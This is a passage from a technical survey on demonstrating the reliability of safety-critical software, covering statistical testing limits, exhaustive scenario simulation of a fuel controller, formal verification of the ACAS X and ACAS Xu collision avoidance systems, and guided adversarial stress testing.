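A feasible test can therefore show that a system that rarely has to act meets even this target. Butler and Finelli did not think this helped with flight control, where the computer must respond about ten times a second or faster. They added that slower systems usually do more computation per input, and that checking an answer can take longer than producing it, so the times in the table are optimistic.

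Computing has become much cheaper since 1993, and testers can now run many copies of a program in simulation. A simulator running 1,000 times faster than real time on each of 10,000 processors would complete 10¹⁰ hours of flight in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. But the result would hold only for the simulated environment. If the disturbance model leaves out a situation that occurs once in ten million flights and always ends in a crash, the true failure probability is at least 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the target, and no number of simulated runs would reveal it. For software that runs quickly, the accuracy of the disturbance model is probably now a greater obstacle than the number of runs.

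Another way to avoid the long test is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more versions fail together on about 3 × 10⁻¹² of inputs. Testing each version is feasible, and the joint failure rate can then be calculated from the individual rates. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can confirm the independence. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs each, and joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently.

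A test could easily miss such a dependence in a more reliable system. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. Two independent versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours, but suppose these two fail together once in ten million. A tester who ran the system for a century would most likely see no joint failure. Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept less demanding reliability targets or give up on demonstrating the targets by experiment.

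### From flight hours to miles

Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 with a Bayesian argument. If all anyone knows about a system is that it has run for t₀ hours without failure, it has a 50:50 chance of surviving another t₀ hours. One derivation treats every possible failure rate as equally plausible at first, then updates on the failure-free hours. The chance of surviving a further t hours is then t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. For the chance of failure in the next ten hours to be 10⁻⁹, t₀ must be 10¹⁰ hours, the same figure that Butler and Finelli obtained.

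Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made the corresponding argument for automated cars in *Driving to safety* (2016). Liu and Feng, in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), cite them for the estimate that evaluating a car's safety by driving would take hundreds of millions of miles. A figure of this size follows from the formulas above. Suppose human drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles, roughly the rate in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car is at least as safe, a developer needs 3/10⁻⁸, or 300 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 14 years to cover them. If the developer changed the driving software during that time, the count would restart from zero under Littlewood's cautious rule.

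Measuring the death rate takes much longer than putting an upper limit on it. To estimate the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, the developer would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 9.6 billion miles and some 440 years of driving. Showing that the car is 20% safer than a human driver requires similar precision.

Testing for more common outcomes takes proportionally fewer miles. For a type of crash that happens 100 times as often as a fatal one, the developer needs about three million failure-free miles, which today's commercial fleets can drive. The developer then has to argue that a car that avoids minor crashes also avoids fatal ones, even though the two may have different causes.

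### Where random runs are enough

Tests of aircraft collision avoidance make a similar substitution, counting near mid-air collisions instead of collisions. Katz and colleagues explain that testers do this partly because they can then treat each aircraft as a point without modelling its shape. The paper puts the chance that a near mid-air collision is an actual collision below 0.1, so a tester who counted collisions would need more than ten times as many runs for the same relative error.

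Testers also simulate only encounters, leaving out the hours when nothing is nearby. Suppose a dangerous encounter arises once in 10,000 flight hours, 2 in 10,000 of these encounters end in a near mid-air collision, and one in ten of those is a collision. The collision rate is then 2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Showing directly that the rate is no higher than this would take 1.5 billion flight hours without a collision. In simulation, the tester only needs to measure how often an encounter ends in a near mid-air collision, which takes half a million encounters for a 10% error. The rate of encounters comes from radar data.

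Lee and colleagues reproduce results that MIT Lincoln Laboratory obtained in this way and presented to RTCA. The laboratory ran a version of ACAS X on three large sets of simulated encounters. If every encounter counted equally, the number of near mid-air collisions the laboratory saw is the number of encounters multiplied by the probability of a near mid-air collision. The standard error can be calculated from that number.

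| Encounter set | Simulated encounters | Probability of a near mid-air collision with ACAS X | Implied number of near mid-air collisions | Relative standard error, if unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 5,956,128 | 1.744 × 10⁻⁴ | about 1,040 | 3.1% |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 3.627 × 10⁻⁴ | about 27,300 | 0.6% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 1.873 × 10⁻² | 1,873 | 2.3% |

On the LLCEM set, the older TCAS had a probability of 2.179 × 10⁻⁴, which implies about 1,300 near mid-air collisions, roughly 260 more than ACAS X. That difference is more than five times its standard error even if the laboratory drew separate encounters for each system, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Random testing was adequate for this comparison. ACAS X fails about once in 5,700 encounters on this set, so random testing finds failures quickly, although Lee and colleagues describe failures in mature systems as extremely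 rare.

The 3.1% depends on whether the laboratory weighted the encounters, which Lee and colleagues do not state. Testers sometimes sample dangerous encounters more often than they happen in real traffic and correct for this by giving each one less weight. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* describes encounters sampled so that all horizontal miss distances up to 10,000 feet and all vertical ones up to 2,000 feet are equally likely, unlike in real traffic.

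If the laboratory used weights, 1,040 is not a count of events. The error could then be smaller than 3.1% if the laboratory simulated many more near mid-air collisions and gave each a small weight, or larger if a few events had most of the weight. For example, if ten events out of 1,000 accounted for 90% of the total, the relative error would be about 28%, and the advantage over TCAS on this set could be due to chance. For the LLCEM set, Lee and colleagues also list the improvement over TCAS as 19.57%, but the two probabilities imply 19.96%.

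Random testing also works for safety systems that act only on demand, such as the one that shuts down a nuclear reactor when a measurement leaves its safe range. Each run is one demand, and the requirement limits the probability of failure per demand. According to Littlewood, the original target for the software protection system at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, was 10⁻⁴. Supporting that target with 99% confidence takes 46,000 failure-free demands, and engineers carried out a test of this kind after the plant received its licence.

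Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that many small embedded programs can be tested enough to support lower failure rates. Claiming a failure probability below 10⁻⁶ per run at 99% confidence takes about 4.6 million tests without a failure. Ashmore's team at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory built an automated test environment for a control algorithm already in service. Each processor core completed 320 tests a second, a speed limited mostly by the time needed to check the answers, so one core could finish 4.6 million tests in about four hours. For software that runs continuously, the same claim, stated per hour, needs 4.6 million hours of testing, which Ashmore calls "stretching the bounds of plausibility".

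### What the formulas take for granted

Both formulas assume that the tests resemble real use, that runs are independent and that the tester recognises every failure. Ladkin and Littlewood consider these conditions much harder to meet than engineers tend to think. They describe a client who wants to use an operating system in a critical application because it has run for about 10⁸ hours without a relevant failure. The operating system receives a long stream of inputs between switching on and off, and the same stream almost never occurs twice. The past hours are far more than the client needs, but they count as evidence only if future inputs have the same distribution, and Ladkin and Littlewood see no practical way to show this.

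They insist that "the same distribution" means an identical one, not a similar one. Some software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job, and a particular combination of inputs switches that mode on. Records of ordinary use would not include that combination. If it occurs occasionally in a new application, the software will fail there, even if it has long worked well elsewhere. In another of their cases, developers assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

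Simulation solves part of this problem because testers choose the distribution and can draw from it independently. More runs reduce the sampling error but not any error in the models of traffic and pilots.

### Adding other evidence

One reply to Butler and Finelli is that nobody judges a system on its failure-free runs alone. Engineers also know how it was designed, what reviewers found in the code and how similar systems have performed. Ladkin and Littlewood mention work that combines a failure-free record with evidence that the software has no faults, to reach stronger but still cautious conclusions. In this approach, called conservative Bayesian inference, the engineer states only a small part of their prior belief, and the method assumes the worst about the rest.

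Suppose that, before testing, an engineer gives a probability θ to the program being free of faults, so that it never fails. With probability 1 − θ, it fails at some unknown rate p. After n failure-free runs, the chance that the next run fails is

P(fault, n safe runs, then a failure) / P(n safe runs)

The top of this fraction is at most (1 − θ) times the largest possible value of p(1 − p)ⁿ, which occurs when p is close to 1/n and equals about 1/(en), where e is about 2.718. The bottom is at least θ, because a program without faults always survives. The chance that the next run fails is therefore at most about

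(1 − θ)/(θen)

With θ = 0.9 and a million failure-free runs, this is about 4 × 10⁻⁸. An engineer who initially considered every value of p equally plausible would get about 10⁻⁶ from the same runs. That engineer would need about a billion failure-free runs to reach 10⁻⁹, compared with about 41 million for θ = 0.9.

The improvement comes entirely from θ, and no feasible amount of testing can show that 0.9 is right. For an engineer who starts at θ = 0.5, the million runs give only 3.7 × 10⁻⁷. Littlewood thinks claims that a complex program is perfect are not believable, but that they can be reasonable for a simple one. At Sizewell B, a much simpler hard-wired system backs up a software system of 100,000 lines. The probability that the two together fail on a demand is then at most

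P(software system fails) × P(backup is imperfect)

This assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect backup fails exactly when the software does. It also assumes that whether the backup is imperfect is independent of whether the software fails on a given demand. Littlewood finds this second assumption more plausible than assuming that two programs fail independently, since whether the backup is perfect is a fixed fact about its design. If the software's failure probability is 10⁻⁴ and the backup has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the combined failure probability is 10⁻⁶. Testing for 10⁻⁶ directly would take 4.6 million demands, while testing the software alone for 10⁻⁴ would take 46,000.

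The intensive testing before Sizewell B was licensed did not represent real demands, so it could not directly support a failure probability. Experts had to weigh the tests informally, together with an analysis of the code and the quality of the development process. According to Littlewood, they agreed that the evidence supported a failure probability of 10⁻³ but not the original 10⁻⁴. The plant met its overall safety requirements with the weaker figure after a review of the wider safety case.

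For its 1992 guidelines on airborne software, DO-178B, RTCA looked for a way to set numerical limits on the probability of software errors. It concluded that "currently available methods" could not give results with the necessary confidence, so the guidelines set no such limits and instead prescribe how to develop and check the software. Littlewood objects that although good practice is necessary, there is no evidence that it is sufficient for a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Even a process with an excellent average record would not settle how reliable one particular new program is. He accepts that the service records of recent airliners bore out the claims engineers had made before the aircraft entered service. But he also mentions the Ariane 5 rocket, which capable engineers built and which was destroyed on its first flight in 1996 after a software error.

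Ashmore points out a practical problem with not estimating how likely software is to fail. Engineers estimate the risk of a whole system by combining the failure probabilities of its parts. Suppose a program and a mechanical part back each other up, and a third part can cause an accident on its own. The mechanical part fails with probability 10⁻² and the third part with probability 10⁻⁵. If the engineers give the program an implausibly low failure probability such as 10⁻³¹, the third part seems to account for all the risk, so they will work on improving it. But if the program's true failure probability is 10⁻², the probability that it and its backup both fail is 10⁻⁴, which is ten times the risk from the third part. An estimate of the program's reliability to within a factor of ten would be enough for this purpose.

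### The curse of rarity

Rare failures also cause problems in building systems with machine learning, which Liu and Feng call the "curse of rarity". A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. At each step, a training algorithm averages over a random batch of data to estimate the gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters. If only a few examples in a million involve danger, most batches contain no information about how to handle it, and such examples become even rarer as the system gets safer.

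Liu and Feng support this with a theorem. They divide the data into routine and safety-critical examples and compare two estimates of the gradient, one that averages over all the data and one that sets the contribution of the routine examples to zero. Both estimates are correct on average if the routine examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average. According to the theorem, the variance of the first estimate is at least 1/p times that of the second, where p is the share of safety-critical examples. Liu and Feng define the rarity r by p = 10⁻ʳ, which makes this factor 10ʳ, and they describe it as exponential growth with rarity.

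Suppose, as a simple case, that the gradients of critical examples all point in the same direction, while those of routine examples are just as large but point in random directions and cancel out. Estimating the gradient with relative error d then takes about 1/(pd²) examples with the filter, as in the formula for measuring a failure probability, and about 1/(p²d²) without it. For p = 10⁻⁴ and an error of 10%, this is a million examples with the filter and ten billion without it.

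The factor of 10ʳ depends on the assumption that the size of an example's gradient is unrelated to whether the example is critical. Liu and Feng argue that this is roughly true early in training, when the parameters are still random, and that the theorem's conditions need not hold strictly in practice. If routine examples produced gradients of exactly zero, however, the two estimates would be identical and filtering would achieve nothing. The learner would still need about 1/(pd²) examples, because critical ones would be just as rare.

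Liu and Feng's paper is a short commentary without new experiments, and its main example of a remedy is their own earlier work on training with only safety-critical data. They write that in perception tasks for automated cars, common objects can outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, while existing methods for rebalancing data usually handle ratios below a thousand to one. But they also note that people typically learn to drive in less than a hundred hours, without needing to see many crashes. A learner with general knowledge can therefore avoid part of the problem, and Liu and Feng suggest that large language models and vision-language models may eventually provide it.

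A guided search that learns from its own runs has the same problem if it is rewarded only for failures. Until it finds one, it has nothing to learn from and does no better than random testing. Lee and colleagues avoided this by also scoring the runs that ended safely, with a larger penalty the further apart the two aircraft stayed.

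## Attempts to cover every scenario

Researchers have covered every scenario that some disturbance models allow, either by restricting the model until they could run all the remaining scenarios or by proving a statement that holds for many scenarios at once.

### A fuel controller with faulty sensors

In *System Level Formal Verification via Model Checking Driven Simulation* (2013), Mancini, Mari and colleagues at Sapienza University of Rome restricted their disturbance model and ran an engine's fuel controller through all 4,023,955 scenarios that the restricted model allowed. They treated the system as a black box and believed theirs was the first exhaustive campaign of this size.

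This is the four-sensor controller from the earlier example of admissible fault sequences, and it comes with Simulink, a program for simulating machines and their software. It regulates the fuel supply of a petrol engine, aiming for 14.6 parts of air to one part of fuel by mass. The sensors measure the throttle angle, the engine speed, the oxygen left in the exhaust and the pressure in the intake manifold. Mancini, Mari and colleagues explain in *Anytime System Level Verification via Parallel Random Exhaustive Hardware In the Loop* (2015) that the controller compensates for the loss of one sensor by supplying more fuel, and shuts the engine down if two or more fail. A run counts as a failure if the simulated fuel–air variable stays at zero for more than a second.

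In the 2013 study, three sensors can develop faults, disturbances change at most once a second, and a run lasts 100 seconds. If any combination of the sensors could be faulty in any second, there would be 2³⁰⁰ scenarios, as many as in the aircraft example with two values per command. The disturbance model's rules exclude almost all of these scenarios.

| Rules in force (each row adds one) | Scenarios over 100 seconds |
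|---|---|
| None | 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ |
| At most one sensor fails in any second | 4¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |
| Each fault takes two steps, one for the fault and one for the repair, and no other fault starts in between | about 10³⁶ |
| At most three faults occur in a run | 4,023,955 |

Mancini and colleagues describe the rules on simultaneous faults and repairs, but they do not mention a limit on the number of faults per run. The limit of three is an inference from their figures. They list the number of scenarios for six horizons between 50 and 100 seconds, and this formula gives all six numbers exactly:

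number of scenarios = Σ 3ʲ × C(h − j, j), summed over j = 0, 1, 2, 3

Here h is the horizon in seconds, j is the number of faults, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. A run with j faults consists of j two-second blocks, one for each fault, and h − 2j ordinary seconds. That makes h − j items in a row, and C(h − j, j) counts the ways to choose which of them are faults. Each fault can affect any one of the three sensors, which gives the factor 3ʲ. A 100-second horizon has one scenario without a fault, 297 with one fault, 42,777 with two and 3,980,880 with three.

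With the limit on faults, going from 50 seconds to 100 multiplies the number of scenarios by nine instead of by about 10¹⁸. Half-second steps would also be feasible, since they would increase the number only about eightfold.

The result depends heavily on the three-fault limit. Allowing a fourth fault would add 269 million scenarios, 67 times as many as the group ran. Running them at the same speed on 64 processors would take more than seven months. A controller that passes every scenario with up to three faults could still fail after a fourth, for example if each fault left a small error in its memory.

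The group also chose a disturbance model under which they knew the controller would pass, because a campaign takes longest when no failure stops it early. The study therefore shows that an exhaustive campaign of this size is feasible, but it was not meant to discover anything new about the controller. The model leaves out simultaneous faults because the controller is designed to shut the engine down when they occur.

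Leaving out some scenarios can be reasonable. Melatti's lecture slides, *System Level Formal Verification*, give the example of an aircraft in violent wind shear, where nobody expects the controller to land safely. But passing verification guarantees correct behaviour only if the engineers have specified all the relevant scenarios, as Nazaria notes in *Simulation Based Formal Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018).

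### How the group ran four million scenarios

The first step was to list the scenarios. The engineer writes the rules as a small program that tracks recent faults and determines which disturbances may come next. In the 2015 paper, Mancini and colleagues illustrate this with one kind of fault, a six-second horizon and a rule that faults must be at least five seconds apart. Each scenario is a string of six digits, with 1 for a fault and 0 for no fault, and there are 64 such strings before the rule is applied.

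A search builds the strings one digit at a time and abandons a string as soon as it breaks the rule. When it reaches 11, it discards all 16 strings that begin that way. Eight strings satisfy the rule. One has no fault, six have a single fault, and 100001 has two faults exactly five seconds apart.

The group adapted a model checker called CMurphi to carry out this search for the fuel controller. A model checker normally skips any state it has already visited, but Melatti points out that this version must revisit states to list every path through them. It produced the four million scenarios in 29 minutes and stored them in a 3.5-gigabyte file.

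The second step divided the list into consecutive slices, one for each processor. With 64 processors, each slice had about 63,000 scenarios. The search generates scenarios with the same beginning one after another, so consecutive slices keep most of those scenarios together.

The third step was to plan when to save and reload the simulator's state, so that it would not repeat the shared beginnings of scenarios within a slice. Mancini and colleagues illustrate this with six scenarios of six steps each. Running each one from the start takes 36 simulated steps. But all six have the same first disturbance and five also have the same second one, so saving the state wherever scenarios diverge reduces the total to 24 steps.

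The planning program reads its slice twice. It marks the points where scenarios diverge on the first reading, and on the second it writes a list of commands for the simulator to save, load, or delete a state, or to apply a disturbance and move forward in time. A saved state of the fuel system takes about 150 kilobytes, and the group allowed each processor to store 100,000 of them. When the storage is full, the program deletes a state that no later scenario needs. If every state is still needed, it deletes the one that would take the fewest steps to recompute.

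Mancini and colleagues proved that these commands reproduce exactly the scenarios on the list and that the campaign reports a failure if and only if one of those scenarios fails. The table shows how long the simulations took.

| Processors | With saved states | Starting every scenario from the beginning |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 29 days 14 hours | not finished after 50 days |
| 16 | 14 days 7 hours | not finished after 50 days |
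| 32 | 6 days 23 hours | 25 days 23 hours |
| 64 | 3 days 9 hours | 12 days 23 hours |

On 64 processors, the plan skipped about 92% of the simulated seconds, but the campaign ran only 3.8 times as fast. Saving and loading states probably offset some of this gain. Each scenario took almost five seconds of processor time on average, even with saved states. Listing the scenarios, dividing them and planning the simulations took less than 0.5% of the total time.

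The campaign was possible because the rules of the disturbance model limited the number of scenarios. Saved states made it 3.8 times faster, but that speedup would make no practical difference with 10³⁶ scenarios to test.

### Stopping an exhaustive campaign early

A campaign can take days or months, so it matters what a tester has learned if it stops partway. Mancini and colleagues address this in their 2015 paper by imagining an adversary who knows the order in which the tester will run the scenarios. If the order is fixed, the adversary can make the last scenario the only one that fails, and the tester learns nothing about this failure from running the first 99% of the list. A cautious tester should assume this worst case, because exhaustive testing is meant to find errors that the designers did not think of.

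Running the scenarios in random order removes the adversary's advantage. Suppose the list contains N scenarios, at least one of which fails. After q runs, the chance that a particular failing scenario has not yet been run is 1 − q/N. The chance that the tester has seen no failure is at most this, because the tester would have to miss every failing scenario. Mancini and colleagues call the chance that an error remains undiscovered the omission probability.

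When several processors work on separate slices, the adversary could put the failing scenario in the slice that has progressed least. If processor i has run qᵢ of the Nᵢ scenarios in its slice, then

omission probability ≤ 1 − (smallest value of qᵢ/Nᵢ)

If every processor has completed 90% of its slice without a failure, the omission probability is at most 10%. It reaches zero when the last slice is finished. This holds for any system, because the proof depends only on the random order, not on the controller's behaviour.

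This 10% is the maximum chance of getting this far without finding an error if one exists. The probability that the controller has an error also depends on the tester's prior belief. For example, a tester who initially thought there was a 50% chance of an error should now put it at no more than about 9%, and one who started at 1% should put it at no more than about 0.1%.

The omission probability also differs from the failure probability, because the random order gives every scenario equal weight. In the fuel controller's list, 98.9% of scenarios contain three faults, since there are far more ways to arrange three faults than one or two. If faults are rare in real engines, most of the campaign tests situations that drivers are least likely to encounter.

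The bound falls linearly as scenarios are tested, so a tester must complete 99% of the campaign to bring it down to 1%. It falls this slowly because it must hold even if only one scenario among millions fails. If 1,000 of the four million scenarios failed, a tester would have about a 0.004% chance of missing all of them in the first 1% of the runs.

A tester who drew scenarios at random with replacement would also find frequent failures quickly, but would repeat many scenarios before seeing them all. Covering the whole list this way would take about 63 million draws on average, almost 16 times the length of the list. Working through a shuffled list tests each scenario exactly once.

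Random order slows the simulation because consecutive scenarios no longer share long beginnings. The simulator has to keep many states for later use, but in this experiment each simulator could store at most 1,800. With fewer processors, each slice is longer, so the simulator has to delete more states that it will need again.

| Parallel processes | Fixed order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 100 hours | 349 hours |
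| 256 | 58 hours | 136 hours |
| 512 | 27 hours | 29 hours |

With 512 processes, the group thus got the bound with almost no overhead. They could also forecast the total running time from the share of scenarios completed. Once a campaign was at least 30% complete, the forecast was within 30% of the true value.

### Longer lists

The group repeated the experiment on another Simulink example, in which a controller moves a cart to balance a pendulum on top of it. The disturbances are irregularities in the rail, which the group represented by changing the cart's weight from 0.455 kilograms to 1.455 or 2.455. The pendulum must be within 0.1 of vertical after two seconds and stay there. With disturbances every tenth of a second for nine seconds, the model allows 3,208,276 scenarios, and 512 processes ran all of them in fixed order in about an hour.

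They also listed 12,948,712 scenarios for the fuel controller over 200 seconds and 35,641,501 for the pendulum, but did not simulate either list because it would have taken too long. The longer fuel list has 3.2 times as many scenarios as the shorter one, each twice as long. If running time grew in proportion to simulated seconds, 512 processes would need about a week to run it. That suggests the practical limit was a few million scenarios, given the group's computers and the time it was willing to spend.

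Melatti describes a later version of the method that does not store the list. It computes how many admissible scenarios there are and can produce any one of them from its number, much as one could find the ten-thousandth word in a dictionary by knowing how many words start with each letter.

The fuel controller's list has 4,023,955 scenarios. Of these, 3,899,959 begin without a fault, and 41,332 begin with a fault in the first sensor, as do the same number for the second and for the third. If the scenarios are in that order, number 4,000,000 must begin with a fault in the third sensor. The program then counts the continuations of that beginning in the same way, and it reaches the complete scenario after at most 100 such decisions. It gets these counts by working backwards from the horizon, adding up the admissible ways to continue from each state of the rules.

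With this method, a tester can run the entire list on many processors, or draw scenarios at random if the list is too long. The method saves little time, however, because the simulations take up nearly all of the testing time. Its main benefit is that engineers can use richer models. In a later fuel model, all four sensors can fail, though only one at a time, and repairs take between 3 and 17 seconds depending on the sensor. In another model, the system under test is the autopilot of the Apollo lunar module. Its three attitude sensors can suffer any of six kinds of noise, and its 16 jets can drop out for two or three time steps.

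### Proofs about ACAS X

A proof can cover continuous disturbances without listing scenarios. In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues published proofs about ACAS X using KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with continuous motion. A theorem prover is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof.

As a simplified example, suppose our aircraft and another approach each other at the same altitude, and the other stays level. ACAS X tells our pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If the pilot accelerates upward at a quarter of g, about 8 feet per second squared, the aircraft reaches this rate in 3.1 seconds, after climbing 39 feet. From then on, its height gain t seconds after the start of the climb is 25t − 39 feet. This exceeds 100 feet, the vertical threshold for a near mid-air collision, after 5.6 seconds.

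The advisory is therefore safe whenever the aircraft need at least 5.6 seconds to come within 500 feet of each other horizontally, even if the pilot accelerates harder or climbs faster than assumed. If the pilot takes five seconds to react, as in Lee and colleagues' simulations, the limit becomes 10.6 seconds. A single inequality covers infinitely many distances, speeds and pilot responses.

Jeannin and colleagues derived conditions of this kind for the range of vertical advisories, with machine-checked proofs. They then compared the conditions with the advisories given by a version of ACAS X under development and found conflicts. A conflict does not necessarily lead to a collision, because ACAS X can issue a better advisory a few seconds later, but it shows the developers where following the first advisory is not enough.

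Their basic model assumes that the aircraft approach each other in a straight line at constant speed and that the other aircraft does not change its vertical rate. It therefore does not cover the near mid-air collisions involving well-timed vertical manoeuvres that Lee and colleagues found.

Probabilistic model checking covers all scenarios by merging equal states, as in the altitude example, and calculates the total probability of failure. The method suits ACAS X because its designers already had a probabilistic model with a finite grid of altitudes, vertical rates and times to closest approach. In 2014 Christian von Essen and Dimitra Giannakopoulou reported that they had built their own model checker, VeriCA, because the available ones were inadequate for ACAS X. VeriCA used memory sparingly and spread the work over several processors.

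The calculation includes sequences too rare for random testing to find. But if a tester analyses ACAS X with the same model its designers used to compute the table of scores, any wrong assumption about pilot behaviour will be in both the system and the test.

### Neural networks in ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a related system for unmanned aircraft, which issues advisories to turn left or right. The table of scores in an early prototype took up more than two gigabytes, too much for some aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate it. Together, the networks needed less than three megabytes. Each has 300 ReLUs, and its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five options: no advisory, or a weak or strong turn in either direction.

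Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues proved that checking such networks is NP-complete, but they also built a tool, Reluplex, that could check these ones. The user specifies a region of inputs and an unacceptable output, and the tool searches the region for an input that produces that output. Reluplex avoids trying most of the 2³⁰⁰ possible on–off patterns by first solving the linear part of the problem without deciding whether each unit is on or off. It then corrects units that violate the ReLU rule, and tries both settings of a unit only if corrections keep failing.

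In most cases, Katz and colleagues proved that the property held for every input in the region. The tool ran out of time on some networks, and it also found violations. In one case, the aircraft had a large vertical separation and the previous advisory was a weak left turn. The network should have either repeated that advisory or cleared the conflict, but the tool found an input for which it did neither. Later tools were much faster, and by 2023 the best entrants in an annual verification competition could settle almost all the standard questions about these networks within minutes.

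None of these results shows that the aircraft avoid a collision, because each covers only one pass through a network. A network can satisfy every property on the list and still steer the aircraft into a collision through a series of individually reasonable turns.

Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran examined the whole sequence in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022). They first modified the system to round positions, angles and speeds to a grid before passing them to the networks. Every state in a grid cell then gets the same advisory, so evaluating the network once covers the infinitely many states in that cell.

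They then worked backwards from a set of states in which the aircraft have collided, computing all the states from which the aircraft could have arrived there one step earlier under each advisory. They discarded those for which the rounded system would have given a different advisory, and repeated the calculation for the rest. If no earlier states remain, the collision cannot happen. If the calculation reaches a state in which an encounter could begin, it has found a possible collision. Working backwards avoids analysing the many encounters that never come close to a collision.

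A collision found this way might exist only because of the rounding. When Bak and Tran could not prove that the system was safe, they kept making the grid finer until they found encounters in which the original networks, without rounding, also allowed a collision. Their analysis showed that the prototype was unsafe, but it did not cover later versions of ACAS Xu.

Bak and Tran tested the system under easy conditions, assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advisories immediately and an intruder that flies straight. A proof of safety under these assumptions would have been weak because it would not have covered an intruder that turns, but a collision is strong evidence that the system is unsafe. Any realistic disturbance model has to allow an intruder to fly straight, so adding more disturbances would not rule out these encounters. They would be harmless in practice only if real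 aircraft moved differently enough from the simulated ones, or if sensor errors happened to improve the advisories.

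## Experiments comparing random runs with guided search

The analyses of ACAS Xu's networks relied on access to their parameters. Testers who have only a compiled program must choose which scenarios to run, either at random or with guidance from earlier runs. Several groups have compared the two approaches on the same simulator, allowing each the same number of runs or the same computing time. Lee and colleagues made this comparison with the ACAS X prototype and the two-aircraft simulator described earlier.

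### Adaptive stress testing

Lee and colleagues call their guided method adaptive stress testing. An adversary controls the disturbances and tries to make the system fail. The adversary is a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error which choices earn the most points. At each time step it picks a disturbance combination, the simulator moves forward, and the adversary receives points under three rules:

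- Each step earns log p(x), where p(x) is the probability density of the chosen disturbances under the disturbance model.
- A run that ends in failure earns a fixed bonus of zero or more.
- A run that ends safely loses d points, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failure.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying densities, so the failure with the most points is also the most likely one. The penalty for a safe run has to be large enough that an unlikely failure scores higher than a likely miss. In the aircraft tests, d is the straight-line distance between the aircraft at their closest point. One near mid-air collision that the search found has a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, so it loses about 40 points in natural logarithms. If d is in feet, a run in which the aircraft pass 1,000 feet apart loses 1,000 points.

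Because the prototype is a black box, the adversary picks a random seed for each second instead of picking the pilots' commands directly. Every disturbance is therefore an ordinary draw from the disturbance model, and the adversary guides the search by choosing which draws to reuse.

Lee and colleagues make this decision with Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm best known from computer programs that play Go. The tree stores beginnings of scenarios, each as a list of seeds. A run goes through four steps:

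1. Starting from the first second, the algorithm follows beginnings it has already stored. At each one it either reuses a seed or tries a new one. It may add a seed only while the number already tried there is below 0.5 × N^0.85, where N is the number of earlier visits. After 2,000 runs it has tried about 320 different opening seconds.
2. To reuse a seed, it picks the one with the highest value of Q + c√(log N / n). Q is the average score of runs that continued with this seed, n is the number of those runs, and c is 100.
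3. When it reaches a beginning that is not in the tree, it adds it and completes the run with random seeds.
4. It updates the averages for every stored seed that the run used, and keeps a copy of the best run so far.

The square-root term stops the search from settling too early on a beginning that happened to do well. Suppose 1,000 runs have passed through a point in the tree. A seed tried five times there gets a bonus of about 118 points, and one tried 50 times gets about 37, so the algorithm picks the less-tried seed unless the other's average is at least 80 points higher.

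A search can save many runs by reusing the beginnings of earlier ones. Suppose a collision requires three manoeuvres in sequence, and a random draw produces each of them one time in 100. Random testing needs a million runs on average. If each manoeuvre reduces the miss distance, a search could find the first in about 100 runs, keep it, and then look for the next, finding all three in about 300 runs. But if the aircraft come closer only when all three manoeuvres occur, the miss distance can't guide the search, which then does no better than random testing.

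### Near mid-air collisions with ACAS X

Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 runs for each, and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them. They also searched 100 three-aircraft encounters, with 1,000 runs for each, and found a near mid-air collision in 25 of them. The two rates are not directly comparable because the two-aircraft encounters came from the radar-based model, while the three aircraft started evenly spaced on a circle and flew towards its centre, timed to meet after about 40 seconds.

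Random testing and the tree search ran for the same amount of time on a laptop, because equal numbers of runs would have favoured the tree search, which needs extra computation between runs. The comparison covered 100 two-aircraft encounters at each of several time limits. The tree search found more near mid-air collisions as the time increased, while random testing found none at any limit. Zero out of 100 means, with 95% confidence, that random testing would succeed in fewer than about 3% of such encounters.

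This result applies to random runs from a fixed starting state, in which only the pilots' commands vary. A tester could also draw a new starting state for every run. The 100 two-aircraft searches used 200,000 runs in total. At the rate that MIT Lincoln Laboratory measured for a later prototype, the same number of random encounters would include about 35 near mid-air collisions. This comparison is rough, because the laboratory's simulations may have differed in other ways. It suggests that random testing can find failures of ACAS X, but that guided search is much better at finding out whether a particular encounter can go wrong.

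Most of the failures had several causes. In the encounter described earlier, the aircraft crossed in altitude before a pilot had responded. They were also turning towards each other, which left less time, and one had made two vertical manoeuvres before its first advisory. In another encounter, one aircraft turned at about 1.5 times the standard rate while the other descended steeply. Testers who varied one factor at a time would probably have missed such cases.

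Some simulated pilots flew against an advisory during the five-second delay before complying with it. ACAS X resolved most of these encounters, and usually failed only when the contrary manoeuvre was very aggressive.

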